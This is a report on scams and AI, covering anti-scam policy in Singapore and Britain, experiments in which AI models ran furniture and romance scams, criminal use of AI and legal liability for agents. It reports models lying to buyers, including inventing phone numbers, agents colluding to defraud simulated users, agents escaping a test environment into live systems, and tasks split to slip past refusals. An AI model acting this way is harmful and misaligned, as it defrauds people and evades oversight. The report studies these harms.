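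Reported scam cases in Singapore fell from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, and losses fell 17.9% to S$913.1 million (The Online Citizen, *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, losses were S$410.6 million, down 17.9% from the same period a year earlier (Xinhua, *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1*, 2026).

The Singapore police's Anti-Scam Command works directly with banks and recovered more than S$140.5 million in 2025, about 15% of that year's losses. The police also sent 32,800 text messages to more than 26,000 people who appeared to be in the middle of a scam, and estimate that this prevented S$267.5 million in losses. That estimate assumes the victims would otherwise have kept paying, which nobody can check. In a two-month operation with five banks, officers used software to automate some of this work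 and disrupted over 600 scam attempts (Singapore Police Force, *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts*, 2026).

In July 2026 the unit became part of a new Cyber Command, which was due to start with about 200 officers and grow to more than 400, according to VCCI's *Singapore steps up fight against cybercrime, scams* (2026). With the 2025 caseload, 200 officers would have about 210 scam and cybercrime cases each.

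Other measures arrived at the same time:

- A law that took effect in 2024 lets the authorities require online platforms to act against scams.
- From October 2025, banks, telephone companies and government services could restrict people who had lent their accounts to scammers.
- The police issued directives to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

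Because so many changes happened at once, nobody can say which one worked. Some fraud also seems to have moved to other platforms and methods. In 2025, cases fell significantly on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram but rose 37.8% on TikTok, and cases in which the caller posed as a government official more than doubled.

### The objections

**Careless customers.** Four American banking associations argue that compulsory refunds would encourage scams (Banking Exchange's *Banking associations criticize new legislation for financial scams*). Someone who expects a refund may take less care before paying. British banks have rejected about 3% of claims because the customer took too little care, and the rate has recently fallen to 2%. These figures may understate carelessness, since banks told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Stronger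 evidence against the associations' argument is that only 24% of consumers knew about the refunds in January 2025. People who don't know about refunds cannot be relying on them, though this could change as the scheme becomes better known.

**False claims.** A customer could also send money to a friend and report it as a scam. British firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. A few firms suspect that the actual number of false claims has risen but say they lack the evidence to reject more.

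The evidence is stronger for the objection that losses shifted elsewhere. British losses on international transfers, which the rules don't cover, were stable from 2020 to 2023, then nearly tripled from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Estimated scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, but they were already growing before the rules took effect. The consumer group Which? (2026) also points to a sharp rise in transfers within the same bank, which the rules don't cover either.

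A bank that must cover fraud losses has a reason to stop any payment that looks odd, including honest ones. Frontier Economics found more delays and warnings, mostly on risky payments, while the use of Faster Payments kept growing. It did not measure how many honest payments banks had stopped. The Digital Economy Council of Australia also warns, in *Scams Prevention Framework codes and rules* (2026), that Australia's duties on banks could entrench "debanking", in which banks turn away lawful businesses that they consider risky.

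The last two objections could decide whether the British scheme is worth its cost. The annual estimates are:

- £73 million less fraud, against £44 million to £56 million in extra costs for the firms, a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.
- Between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, if the rules caused all the growth in international scams and also prevented £18 million of scams that victims have yet to report.
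- Between a £29 million loss and a £2 million gain, if we also subtract the £6 million to £25 million that the regulator had expected delayed payments to cost consumers.

The third result combines two sets of estimates and is deliberately pessimistic. Frontier Economics thinks the true balance is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rules. These sums exclude refunds, which move losses from victims to banks without reducing them. The banks repaid a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud, so their total refund bill did not rise.

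### Should platforms pay too?

British banks object that they alone pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. Scams that start on online platforms make up 69% of authorised push payment (APP) scams and 30% of the money lost, while those that start with calls and texts make up 12% of scams and 31% of the money. A bank sees only the payment, often after the scammer has coached the victim on what to say. A social network could have refused the advertisement weeks earlier, but it owes nothing under the refund rules for having run it. UK Finance wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose tougher duties on the largest platforms.

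Making platforms share the cost of refunds would slow payment unless the law set each company's share in advance. Britain can require payment within five days because the two banks split the cost regardless of fault. Australia's approach covers platforms, but someone has to work out which company failed. A fixed share for platforms would avoid that inquiry, though a platform with good controls would then pay as much per scam as one with none. Good controls would still save the platform money by reducing the number of scams, and British banks already have that incentive.

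The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) plans to publish data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use (PSR, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*). It has also scheduled a formal consultation on the refund rules for December (PSR, *APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

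## How well can AI agents commit fraud today, and at what cost?

For a few cents, AI agents can already carry a simple scam conversation through to payment, at least against simulated buyers. In a small trial with real people, an agent persuaded more participants to do what it asked than trained humans did. For ethical reasons, neither experiment took money from anyone. Insiders and AI companies describe criminals who mostly use AI to help human scammers work faster.

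### Free furniture, paid delivery

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure tested a fraud common on buy-and-sell sites. The seller lists patio furniture for free, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and delivers nothing. If the buyer hesitates, the seller offers to take $35 now and $35 on delivery. Squire had ten commercial AI models play the seller. Each held 30 conversations with each of four kinds of buyer, from trusting to guarded, or 1,200 conversations in all. The same model also played the buyer.

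The buyer paid in 737 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. The models differed widely:

| Model playing the seller | Conversations in which the buyer paid | What usually happened in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 0% | The model refused |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 21% | The seller agreed to payment on delivery |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 48% | The model warned the buyer |
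| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 65% | The seller agreed to payment on delivery |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro (OpenAI) | 75% | The seller agreed to payment on delivery |
| Five open-weight models, four of them Chinese | 74% to 87% | A guarded buyer walked away |

Refusal counts alone are a misleading measure of safety. Opus refused or warned the buyer in only seven of its 120 conversations, but it let the buyer pay on delivery in 88, so the buyer lost nothing. But in 133 conversations, the seller identified the deal as a possible scam in its messages or private reasoning, and the buyer still paid. In one of these, the model reasoned that the sale was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver".

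When the seller went ahead with the sale, three of the four kinds of buyer paid 87% to 92% of the time. The fourth, the guarded buyer, wanted some sign of a person they could find again, and paid only 21% of the time. Several models met that demand by inventing a name or telephone number. One model gave guarded buyers a false number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

These rates do not predict how real people would behave. The buyers were models whose instructions described a simulation and made them want the furniture. When the same model plays both roles, being easy to fool as a buyer also raises its score as a swindler. Squire also tested only one scam, at one price and in English. Some models suspected a test, mostly the ones that declined to take part, so the models that look safer may be slightly less safe than these results suggest.

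### The price of a conversation

Both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. The cost per payment ranged from under half a cent for four of the models to about 13 cents for Opus, which buyers paid least often of the models that took part.

The average conversation cost about 1.5 cents, which the $5-an-hour worker in the earlier decoy example earns in 11 seconds. If that worker spent half an hour on each conversation, one buyer in 14 would have to pay $35 just to cover wages. At 1.5 cents per conversation, one buyer in 2,300 would be enough. The scam could therefore cover the cost of its conversations even if real buyers were a thousand times harder to persuade than Squire's simulated ones.

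A working scam also needs a listing, an account that the site's moderators don't remove, and a way to collect and move the money. Squire did not test these, and they probably now cost a scammer more than the conversation does.

### A week of texting

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on real people. It studies romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

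The trial imitated the trust-building stage. Participants agreed to text each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. They thought the study was about online relationships and that both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. The human partners had six hours of training based on real scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

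Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) did as the AI asked and four (18%) did as the human asked. Participants also rated the AI higher on trust and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described its company as "almost addictive". Some suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its denial. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one.

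The gap between the partners is large, but it is based on six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, which may explain some of the difference. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger, and the human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have.

Other features of the trial may make its results understate the danger. The participants came mostly from a university community and were probably more at ease with technology than many fraud victims. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current models.

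Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly flagged any of them. But one of the filters caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. The early weeks of a romance scam look like friendly conversation, so a filter that checks one message at a time finds nothing to flag.

Agents can also work by voice. Figueiredo and colleagues built a system that makes scam calls with an AI model and a synthetic voice. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people judge such voices, reports that the system extracted sensitive information at substantial rates in controlled experiments.

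### Agents that work together

AI agents can divide up the work of fraud, as human gangs do. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all played by AI models. The fraudsters could post, comment on each other's posts and send private messages to the users.

When the fraudsters could also coordinate in private, they defrauded 41% of the users, up from 17% when they could not. They contacted 41% of targets from at least two accounts. The success rate per conversation rose from 11% after five rounds to 60% after 40.

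The results depended heavily on which model simulated the users. With another model as the fraudster, the share of users defrauded fell from 11% to 1% when the researchers replaced the users' model with a stronger one. Nobody knows how real people would compare with either model, and they vary far more than copies of one model do.

The simulation also had one fraudster for every ten users, probably far more than on a real network. With 500 users instead of 100, the share defrauded fell from 12% to 1.4%, or from 12 users to seven. The fraudsters could post only as often as ordinary users, a limit Ren and colleagues set so they wouldn't be too easy to detect. Criminals who could open many more accounts might not face that limit.

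### What criminals do with AI now

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers who had survived trafficking, and 30 were managers, money launderers, AI specialists or others in senior roles. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

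All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in drafts to improve the tone, translated messages into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and asked for replies based on the chat so far. A few groups were testing systems that let one worker handle more victims at once. There were reports of AI handling the first contact, but nobody described a scam that ran from start to finish without people.

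OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly found that criminals among the company's users were adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of designing new ones around it. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), a case study from the same month, describes networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation, impersonation and replies to victims.

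OpenAI's 2026 reports describe AI as one tool among several. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that targeted social media advertisements seem to have been a major source of engagement in one romance scam. Criminals may also use different models at different stages, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so one AI company may see only part of a scheme. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a tip from WhatsApp led to the discovery of a Cambodian group that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams.

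Anthropic (2025) included a romance scam bot powered by AI models among its case studies. This sounds closer to automation, though such a bot could also draft messages for a person to send. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) again lists scams and fraud among the misuse the company stopped, this time between December 2025 and August 2026.

These reports cover only accounts the companies caught, and a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no account to catch. The reports are therefore good evidence that criminals use AI to help human scammers, but they cannot show how rare fully automated scams are.

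### Why keep human workers?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI models. Romance-baiting scams need much more conversation than Squire's, which may explain why Squire's cost was only 2.5 cents per payment. Squire's buyers usually paid within three or four turns, while the simulated romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues used to test filters ran to 30 to 50 turns a day.

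A week of such conversation would cost about $1 to $1.50 at roughly 0.4 cents a turn, and more if the model had to reread a long history before each reply. If a trafficked worker cost the compound $60 a week, an invented figure, and handled 40 victims at once, the labor would cost $1.50 a week per victim, so the insiders' claim is plausible. It may not stay true for long, because AI prices are falling while workers still need guards, food and housing.

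People will probably run the last stage of a romance-baiting scam for longer than the earlier ones. That stage is short, it brings in all the money, and a mistake can waste weeks of work, so the gangs give it to their most experienced people. Their pay is small compared with what they take from each victim.

### Counting AI in the complaints

The FBI began to count losses to AI-related scams in its report on 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026):

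| 2025 | AI-related | All | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2% |
| Losses | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |
| Investment fraud losses | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise losses | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |

The FBI applies the "AI related" label when the information reported refers to artificial intelligence. The label therefore misses victims who never realised that AI wrote the messages, and it could include people who lost money to a fake "AI trading" fund that used no AI. It also does not distinguish a person who used AI to polish a letter from an agent that ran the whole conversation.

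The FBI thinks the gap between the investment figures shows that many victims don't realise how much AI was involved. The gap could also mean that most investment scams used little AI. The interviews from the compounds support the FBI's view, since every insider asked about AI in 2024 and 2025 used it daily. If that is typical of the large gangs, scammers have used AI in far more than 7% of investment fraud, though mostly for writing and translation.

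Cloned voices account for a small part of the reported losses, despite the attention they get. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which the caller may imitate a relative in trouble. The FTC's total for 2025 covers scams of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much AI contributed.

### What is new

**AI could make conversation nearly free.** The post, the telephone and internet calling each made it cheaper to reach people, but a person still had to talk to those who responded. In the earlier robocall example, a million recorded calls led to 5,000 conversations, a year's work for one salesperson. If an AI voice agent costs a fraudster the 10 to 30 cents per interaction estimated for AI decoys, it could handle all 5,000 for $500 to $1,500, a small fraction of a salesperson's yearly pay.

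This also changes which targets are profitable. To save labour, compound workers ask about a target's job, family and investments in the first few conversations, then drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. An agent that can keep talking for a few cents has little reason to drop anyone, and thefts of $35, too small for any boiler room, become worthwhile.

**Automated fraud may leave police with no call centre to raid.** Police can raid scam compounds, as they could the old boiler rooms. The compounds need buildings, guards and the protection of local officials. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and they expect raids on the compounds to push the gangs towards automation. An automated operation needs far fewer people, so it has fewer potential witnesses and can move more easily. It would still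 need accounts, computers and somewhere to receive the money.

**Each message can be different.** According to the FBI, AI lets investment scammers generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. The car-warranty robocalls, by contrast, all played much the same message. Varied wording is already common in scam texts. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams reported on Reddit, found that more than 95% of the scams in its data were similar in meaning but not in sentence structure. The researchers could not tell how many of the messages AI had written. Filters that look for repeated sentences would miss most such messages, whether or not AI wrote them, but other filters could still look for a reused link, telephone number or payment account.

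## Who answers in law when an AI agent defrauds someone?

A person who uses an AI agent to defraud people answers for it under the same laws as anyone else who commits fraud. The law is less clear when an agent deceives a customer and nobody running it intended that. It is also unclear how far a company must answer for selling AI that other people use to commit fraud.

### A swindler who uses an agent

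Wire fraud requires a scheme to defraud and an interstate message that helps carry it out, but a human doesn't have to write the message. A swindler who uses an agent to collect delivery fees for nonexistent furniture has both the scheme and the intent, and the agent's texts are the messages. Hacking law is similar. When software commits a crime for a gang, the people who meant to profit could face charges, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

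An AI agent may make its operator's intent easier to prove. The owner of a boiler room could claim that a salesperson had strayed from the script. An agent's operator has to tell it what to do, usually in writing, and a jury could read those instructions. But investigators would first have to find the instructions, and a swindler who runs an open-weight model on a rented computer abroad can delete them.

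### When nobody meant to deceive

Suppose instead that an honest furniture shop tells an AI agent to take as many deposits as it can. The agent promises delivery on Friday, although the shop won't have a van until the following month, and 200 customers pay $70 each. The owner never sees the messages. Agents do invent such details. When Megan Squire tested AI models as furniture sellers, one gave wary buyers a false telephone number in 16 conversations. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that in hacking, too, an agent may pursue its assigned goal by methods its owner did not authorise.

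If a salesman had knowingly made those false promises, prosecutors could charge him with wire fraud. They could perhaps charge the shop too, because American courts can hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit on the job. But that depends on an employee having criminal intent. Prosecutors can't charge the AI agent, and the owner didn't intend to deceive anyone, so there may be no crime.

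Lawyers argued over the same gap in hacking law in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, with no direct human instruction (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). Chris Painter, president of the AI testing group METR, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for a cybersecurity test and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

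Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But he said an indictment would be difficult because hacking laws and some other criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

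Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to that law, as it now stands, for such cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, disagreed, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. After several incidents, he thinks, letting another happen is at least "knowing".

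The gap is probably wider for fraud. OpenAI set its agents to hack, though only inside a test, while the furniture shop set its agent to sell, which is lawful. But Kajunju's reasoning also applies to the shop. An owner who has read 20 complaints about false delivery dates and leaves the agent running will find it much harder to deny intending the next false date.

### Ferguson's tool

Consumer protection law does not have this gap. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices whether or not the company meant to deceive, so the FTC would only need to show that the delivery promises were likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

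FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson took this approach to agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He said that people who talk about agents as if they were human are trying to shield companies from liability. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, interprets his remark that "audit trails tell the real story" as effectively setting a standard. On that reading, companies will need records of who authorised each task, what the agent had permission to do and what limits applied.

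Ferguson's comparison works best when the agent does what its owner asked. The shop asked its agent to get deposits but didn't ask it to lie. The FTC could still sue the shop, because the shop chose to run the agent and its customers relied on what the agent told them.

Ferguson and Ohm partly agree. Ohm also told the senators that the FTC Act could reach AI companies, as could state laws on negligence and defective products. But Ferguson wants to use existing law before Congress writes more, while Ohm asked for new legislation imposing strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. Liu reports that Ohm proposed it for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. Under that proposal, someone who lost only money would still depend on existing law.

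Customers would not always get their money back under those laws. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling, the FTC could stop the shop's false promises more easily than it could refund the $14,000. To get refunds, it would have to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, and an owner who never saw the messages might win on that point. If the agent had made its promises by phone instead of in a chat window, the FTC could probably use the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which allows refunds without that proof. Customers could also sue the shop for breach of contract, though few people would go to court over $70.

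The FTC has begun to examine AI agents, but so far because of hacking rather than fraud. On 30 September an FTC official said the agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which the other two have used to investigate incidents. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls the inquiry the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. Any view the FTC forms on what controls a company must place on its agents could also apply to agents that lie to customers.

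A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September under the state's computer-access law. The group is not asking for damages. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### Rytr and the maker of the tool

A swindler usually rents AI from a company that has no part in the fraud. In its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, the FTC tested how far such a company is responsible. One of Rytr's features wrote a detailed customer review after a user chose a tone and typed a few words.

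In September 2024 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, announced a settlement with Rytr. The majority's reasoning had two parts:

- Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive, because the reviews contained specific details that the user had not supplied and that would almost certainly be false. Some customers had produced hundreds of reviews, and a few had produced tens of thousands.
- The feature was also an unfair practice, because it was likely to cause substantial harm to shoppers and honest competitors and offered little or no benefit in return.

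The order barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, and Melissa Holyoak joined him. He argued that an unfairness case requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and that possible misuse by customers was not enough. He warned that punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool on that basis went beyond the FTC's authority and would discourage innovation. After Ferguson became chairman, the FTC withdrew the order at the end of 2025. It concluded that the original case did not meet the FTC Act's legal requirements and placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

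The majority could fairly argue that a button for writing reviews of things the writer may never have used has few honest purposes, unlike a general writing assistant. The other side also had a point, because the case rested on what the reviews could do, not on a count of shoppers they had fooled. The FTC has an easier case when it can show that fake reviews appeared and led people to buy something.

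Ferguson's views on Rytr and on agents are consistent if whoever gives the instruction is responsible. OpenAI ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it was both developer and user, while Rytr's customers gave the instructions for their reviews. By the same reasoning, a swindler who runs a furniture scam with a commercial model is responsible for it, and the developer is not unless another rule applies.

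One such rule is the ban on knowingly giving "substantial assistance" to a telemarketer who breaks the law. A company that sold voice agents to a fraudulent call room and ignored the complaints could face the same kind of claim as the payment processor Universal. The rule did not apply to Rytr because its reviews had nothing to do with telemarketing.

It is hard to say what an AI company "knows". Some of Squire's models wrote that a deal might be a scam, and the buyer still paid. If a developer's logs contained such a note, the developer could say that no employee had read it, and the FTC could answer that the developer had chosen not to look. A rule that treated unread logs as knowledge would push developers to monitor their models but also give them a reason to keep fewer logs, which is the opposite of what Ferguson wants.

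### The fake Biden call

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters heard an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice suggest that they skip the state's Democratic primary and "save" their votes for the general election. The calls led to action against both Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind them, and a company that carried them. The case did not involve theft, but it shows how the law treated a deceptive AI voice.

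The next month, the FCC unanimously ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. Kramer's message was a recording, so the act already covered it. The ruling matters more for an agent that holds a live conversation, because its maker might otherwise have argued that the act did not apply without a recording. An AI caller therefore needs consent to phone a mobile number, except in emergencies or where an exemption applies, and must name the business behind the call at the start. Both duties apply whether or not the caller lies. In August 2024 the FCC also proposed requiring callers to disclose that they are using AI.

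The FCC fined Kramer for the false number his calls displayed, not for the fake voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act bans knowingly sending false caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine in May 2024 and ordered it in September, according to its *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025). Because intent to cause harm was enough, the FCC did not have to show that Kramer sought money or property, which a wire fraud prosecutor would have to prove.

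New Hampshire also brought criminal charges against Kramer, 11 of felony voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He admitted he was behind the calls but said he wanted to warn people about AI. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 charges.

Kramer did not pay the fine in 2024, and that December the FCC referred it to the Justice Department, which has until September 2029 to sue. Under the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on FCC fines, he does not have to pay unless the government sues and wins.

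Lingo Telecom, the company that had vouched for the false number, settled for $1 million within seven months of the calls. It had broken a specific FCC rule on checking caller ID and needed the FCC's goodwill to stay in business. No comparable rule specified what Rytr had to check.

### Political calls without consent

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. The exemption would cover all noncommercial political callers, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). It would limit each caller to three calls to a line in 30 days and require a way to opt out. Similar calls to home landlines have been exempt from the consent requirement since 1992.

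The group said AI would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. Its president, David McIntosh, pointed out that the FCC already exempts some calls about parcels and bank accounts, and argued that political speech deserves at least as much constitutional protection. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, told the Associated Press that the change would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

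The National Consumer Law Center called the limit meaningless because so many committees could each make the maximum number of calls (Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). Ten committees could place 30 calls to one phone in a month. Callers would also have ten days to honour a request to stop, so a voter who asked in the last week of a campaign might keep getting calls until the election.

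The consent rule has also given the FCC a way to punish deceptive political calls without proving deception. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent a recorded message to tens of thousands of people in mainly Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. With the exemption, similar calls within the limits might not break that act, though laws against voter intimidation and false caller ID would still apply.

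The FCC could have ruled in late October, but the petition was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

### Bills in Congress

By 3 August 2026 Congress had not passed any of the AI fraud bills in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The only AI law that the tracker lists as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, concerns intimate images. The main proposals on fraud are:

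| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | Make it a crime to pose as a real or imaginary person through a realistic digital impersonation, with intent to defraud | Introduced in March 2026 |
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Raise penalties for financial crimes that use AI | Introduced |
| Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act | Ban AI impersonation with intent to defraud; require callers and texters to disclose AI that imitates a human | Introduced |
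| QUIET Act | Require robocallers to disclose AI; raise penalties for some AI impersonation | Introduced |
| SCAM Act | Require online platforms to verify advertisers and take reasonable steps against fraudulent advertisements | Introduced |
| H.R. 2152 | Have federal agencies write a strategy on AI fraud against financial institutions | Approved by a House committee in May 2026 |

The progress of H.R. 2152 comes from Bloomberg Law's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026), and the rest from Steptoe.

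The first two bills mostly address deliberate fraud, which the wire fraud law already punishes with up to 20 years in prison. Representative Neal Dunn, a sponsor of the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, said the law must keep up with AI (Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud*). But most past amendments to the wire fraud law also raised penalties, and a longer sentence does little to deter a swindler whom nobody can find. The AI Fraud Accountability Act also provides for cooperation with foreign police, which may be more useful than its new crime.

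The disclosure bills would do more about an agent that misleads people by accident than about one used for deliberate fraud. A shop that hid its use of an AI caller would break the rule regardless of its intent, but a swindler would ignore the rule, much as fraudulent telemarketers ignored the Do Not Call Registry.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired the September hearing, announced a bill that deals with intent more directly. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness means ignoring a serious risk, so it is easier to prove than intent, but a careful company would still not be liable. Roll Call describes the bill as a response to hacking. If it also covered fraud, the furniture shop's customers could argue that the owner was reckless to give an agent a sales target and never check its promises.

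Other bills would make it easier to find out who is responsible for an agent. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want NIST, the federal standards agency, to write standards that help companies identify the agents on their networks and the people behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's bill would have the FTC create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

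The White House wants Congress to strengthen enforcement against AI fraud without creating a new AI regulator. Its policy framework of March 2026, which Legis1 summarises, would leave the work to existing agencies with relevant expertise.

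## At which points could AI-run fraud be stopped?

Suing or prosecuting the person behind an AI agent can take years, so stopping a fraud while it is running depends largely on the companies whose services the agent needs. A network of fake dating apps shows what those companies can see and how a fraudster evades them. The network is closer to an automated fraud than anything the scam-compound insiders described.

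### A dating service with few people on it

According to Anthropic, a Chinese app studio used the company's Claude models to build more than 20 dating apps for American users and to pose as most of the people on them. The apps advertised that everyone on them was human. Users swiped through about three AI personas for every real person and bought coins to keep sending messages. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and handled roughly 2.36 million messages. At an assumed rate of one message a minute for eight hours a day, the same work would take about 350 people.

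The studio still hired gig workers for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls and following users back on social media. In February 2026, OpenAI described a similar but smaller operation, a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia that combined an automated chatbot with staff who typed prompts by hand.

A fraud like this passes through several companies, and each sees a different part of it:

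| Service | Who could act | What they can see | How quickly | The fraudster's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | The provider | Prompts and replies, if it keeps them | A refusal is instant; a ban follows an investigation | A new account, a reseller or an open-weight model |
| App store or social platform | Its operator | Accounts, listings and user reports | At review, then after complaints | A new name |
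| Telephone number | The telephone company | Who rents the number, and how many calls it makes | Blocking is instant; a traceback takes hours or days | Another company, or a SIM box |
| Email | The email provider | Sender, links and text | Before delivery | A new address |
| Payment | Banks and card processors | Payee, amount and disputes | Before the money leaves, or within days | A new account or processor |

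### What a model provider can see

Claude handled the personas' conversations, but recognising the deception required comparing them with what the apps told their customers. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot and did not mention the coins or the promise of real people. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its private reasoning but still replied in character.

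The Cambodian group that OpenAI banned in 2026 left clearer evidence because it also used ChatGPT for office work. Its members made images of forged passports and legal notices, and kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Their messages suggest they may have contacted hundreds of targets.

WhatsApp provided the tip that started that investigation. It can see which accounts contact many strangers and which ones users report, but it cannot read users' encrypted messages. OpenAI can read the drafts but cannot see who receives them, so each company can give the other useful information. OpenAI also passed further signals to other companies and the authorities.

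Fraudsters can also hide what they are doing by splitting up the work. In a case involving phishing pages and spyware, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the user spread the work over small, harmless-looking sessions.

### Bans, and how long they last

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026), nearly eight times as many. These totals don't show how many swindlers lost access, because they cover every kind of violation, including use from countries the company doesn't serve, and one person can hold thousands of accounts.

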